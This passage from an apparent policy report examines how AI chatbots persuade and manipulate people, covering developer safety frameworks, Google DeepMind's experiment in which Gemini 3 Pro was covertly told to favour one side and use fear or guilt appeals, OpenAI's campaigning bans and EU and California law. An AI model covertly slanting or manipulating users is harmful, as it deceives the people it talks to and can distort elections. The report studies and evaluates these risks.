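OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the subject again under another name, listing "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference, among the risks that OpenAI considers. The company sets capability levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons but not for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It thinks monitoring after release is often a better safeguard than testing beforehand. These arrangements may change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules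 after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework in August 2026.

There is a reasonable case for monitoring models after release, because Kalla's eight-week experiment suggests that a model's effect depends on how people come across it, which a test before release can't reproduce. But monitoring by the developer would be little help if the developer were steering its users, and none of the experiments tests whether monitoring reduces persuasion.

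Google DeepMind tests its models for manipulation in experiments with people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), 10,101 people in the US, Britain and India considered a question about public policy, finance or health. Some talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to favour one side, while others read cards with arguments slanted the same way. In half of the conversations, the model also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Google DeepMind (2026) describes these evaluations as the foundation for how it tests its models.

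On public policy, the conversations changed views more than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition. The model used manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of its replies when told to and 8.8 percent otherwise, but the two versions didn't differ significantly in their effects. Counting such tactics is therefore a poor way to predict how far a chatbot will move people's views on policy. (In finance and health, the instructions to manipulate did increase some of the effects.)

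Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets a critical level for models that can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, where severe harm could reasonably result. The company marks this level as exploratory, and the definition doesn't specify how large a change counts as substantial. If an experiment measures a 5-point shift in views on deportation, someone still has to decide whether that is too much.

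### Rules on political campaigning

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbid anyone to use its services to produce or distribute campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The ban covers texts to voters, personalised adverts, public campaign chatbots and using AI to decide who gets which message. Campaigns may use AI for research, internal planning and help with speeches that a person will deliver.

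A chatbot like the one that texted Wisconsin voters would break these rules if it ran on an OpenAI model, and so would mass messages about a ballot measure on felon voting. A stream of posts supporting deportation that mentioned no candidate, party or ballot measure seems to fall outside the definition of campaigning, although OpenAI's separate bans on lobbying and fake comments might apply.

The experiments support some parts of this rule better than others. The case for banning campaign chatbots is stronger, because chatbots changed views substantially in several studies. The case against personalised messages is weaker, because they showed no clear advantage over generic ones in studies that compared the two on political issues. A person can also read out an AI-written speech, and the label experiment gives no reason to think the speech would be less persuasive.

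The greater weakness of OpenAI's rules is that campaigns can avoid them by running an open model on their own computers. In the 720-message experiment, an open model with 7 billion parameters was about as persuasive as a leading commercial one.

### Disclosure and manipulation law

The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use AI-generated or manipulated content to label it, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Two similar bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023 didn't pass. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, nearly everyone believed the labels, which suggests that labels work as a way to tell people what they are reading. The experiment doesn't support the claim that labels make a text less persuasive. There is better evidence for stating the model's instructions, which is closer to the warning that Orchinik and Rand tested.

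Article 5 of the same act prohibits AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". This test is hard to apply to someone who comes to favour more deportations after a misleading conversation, because the harm to that person may be slight even if millions of such conversations could affect an election. Akbulut and colleagues also point out that researchers can't ethically cause real harm to participants. Experiments can therefore show that a chatbot changes views, but they can't directly show that it causes significant harm.

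The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission, so it would not cover a campaign that runs a small open model.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act concerns catastrophic risks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both this act and the European code. The severe harms the framework describes include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A covert campaign that changed the result of a referendum on deportation could be a serious abuse of power and still fall far below those figures.
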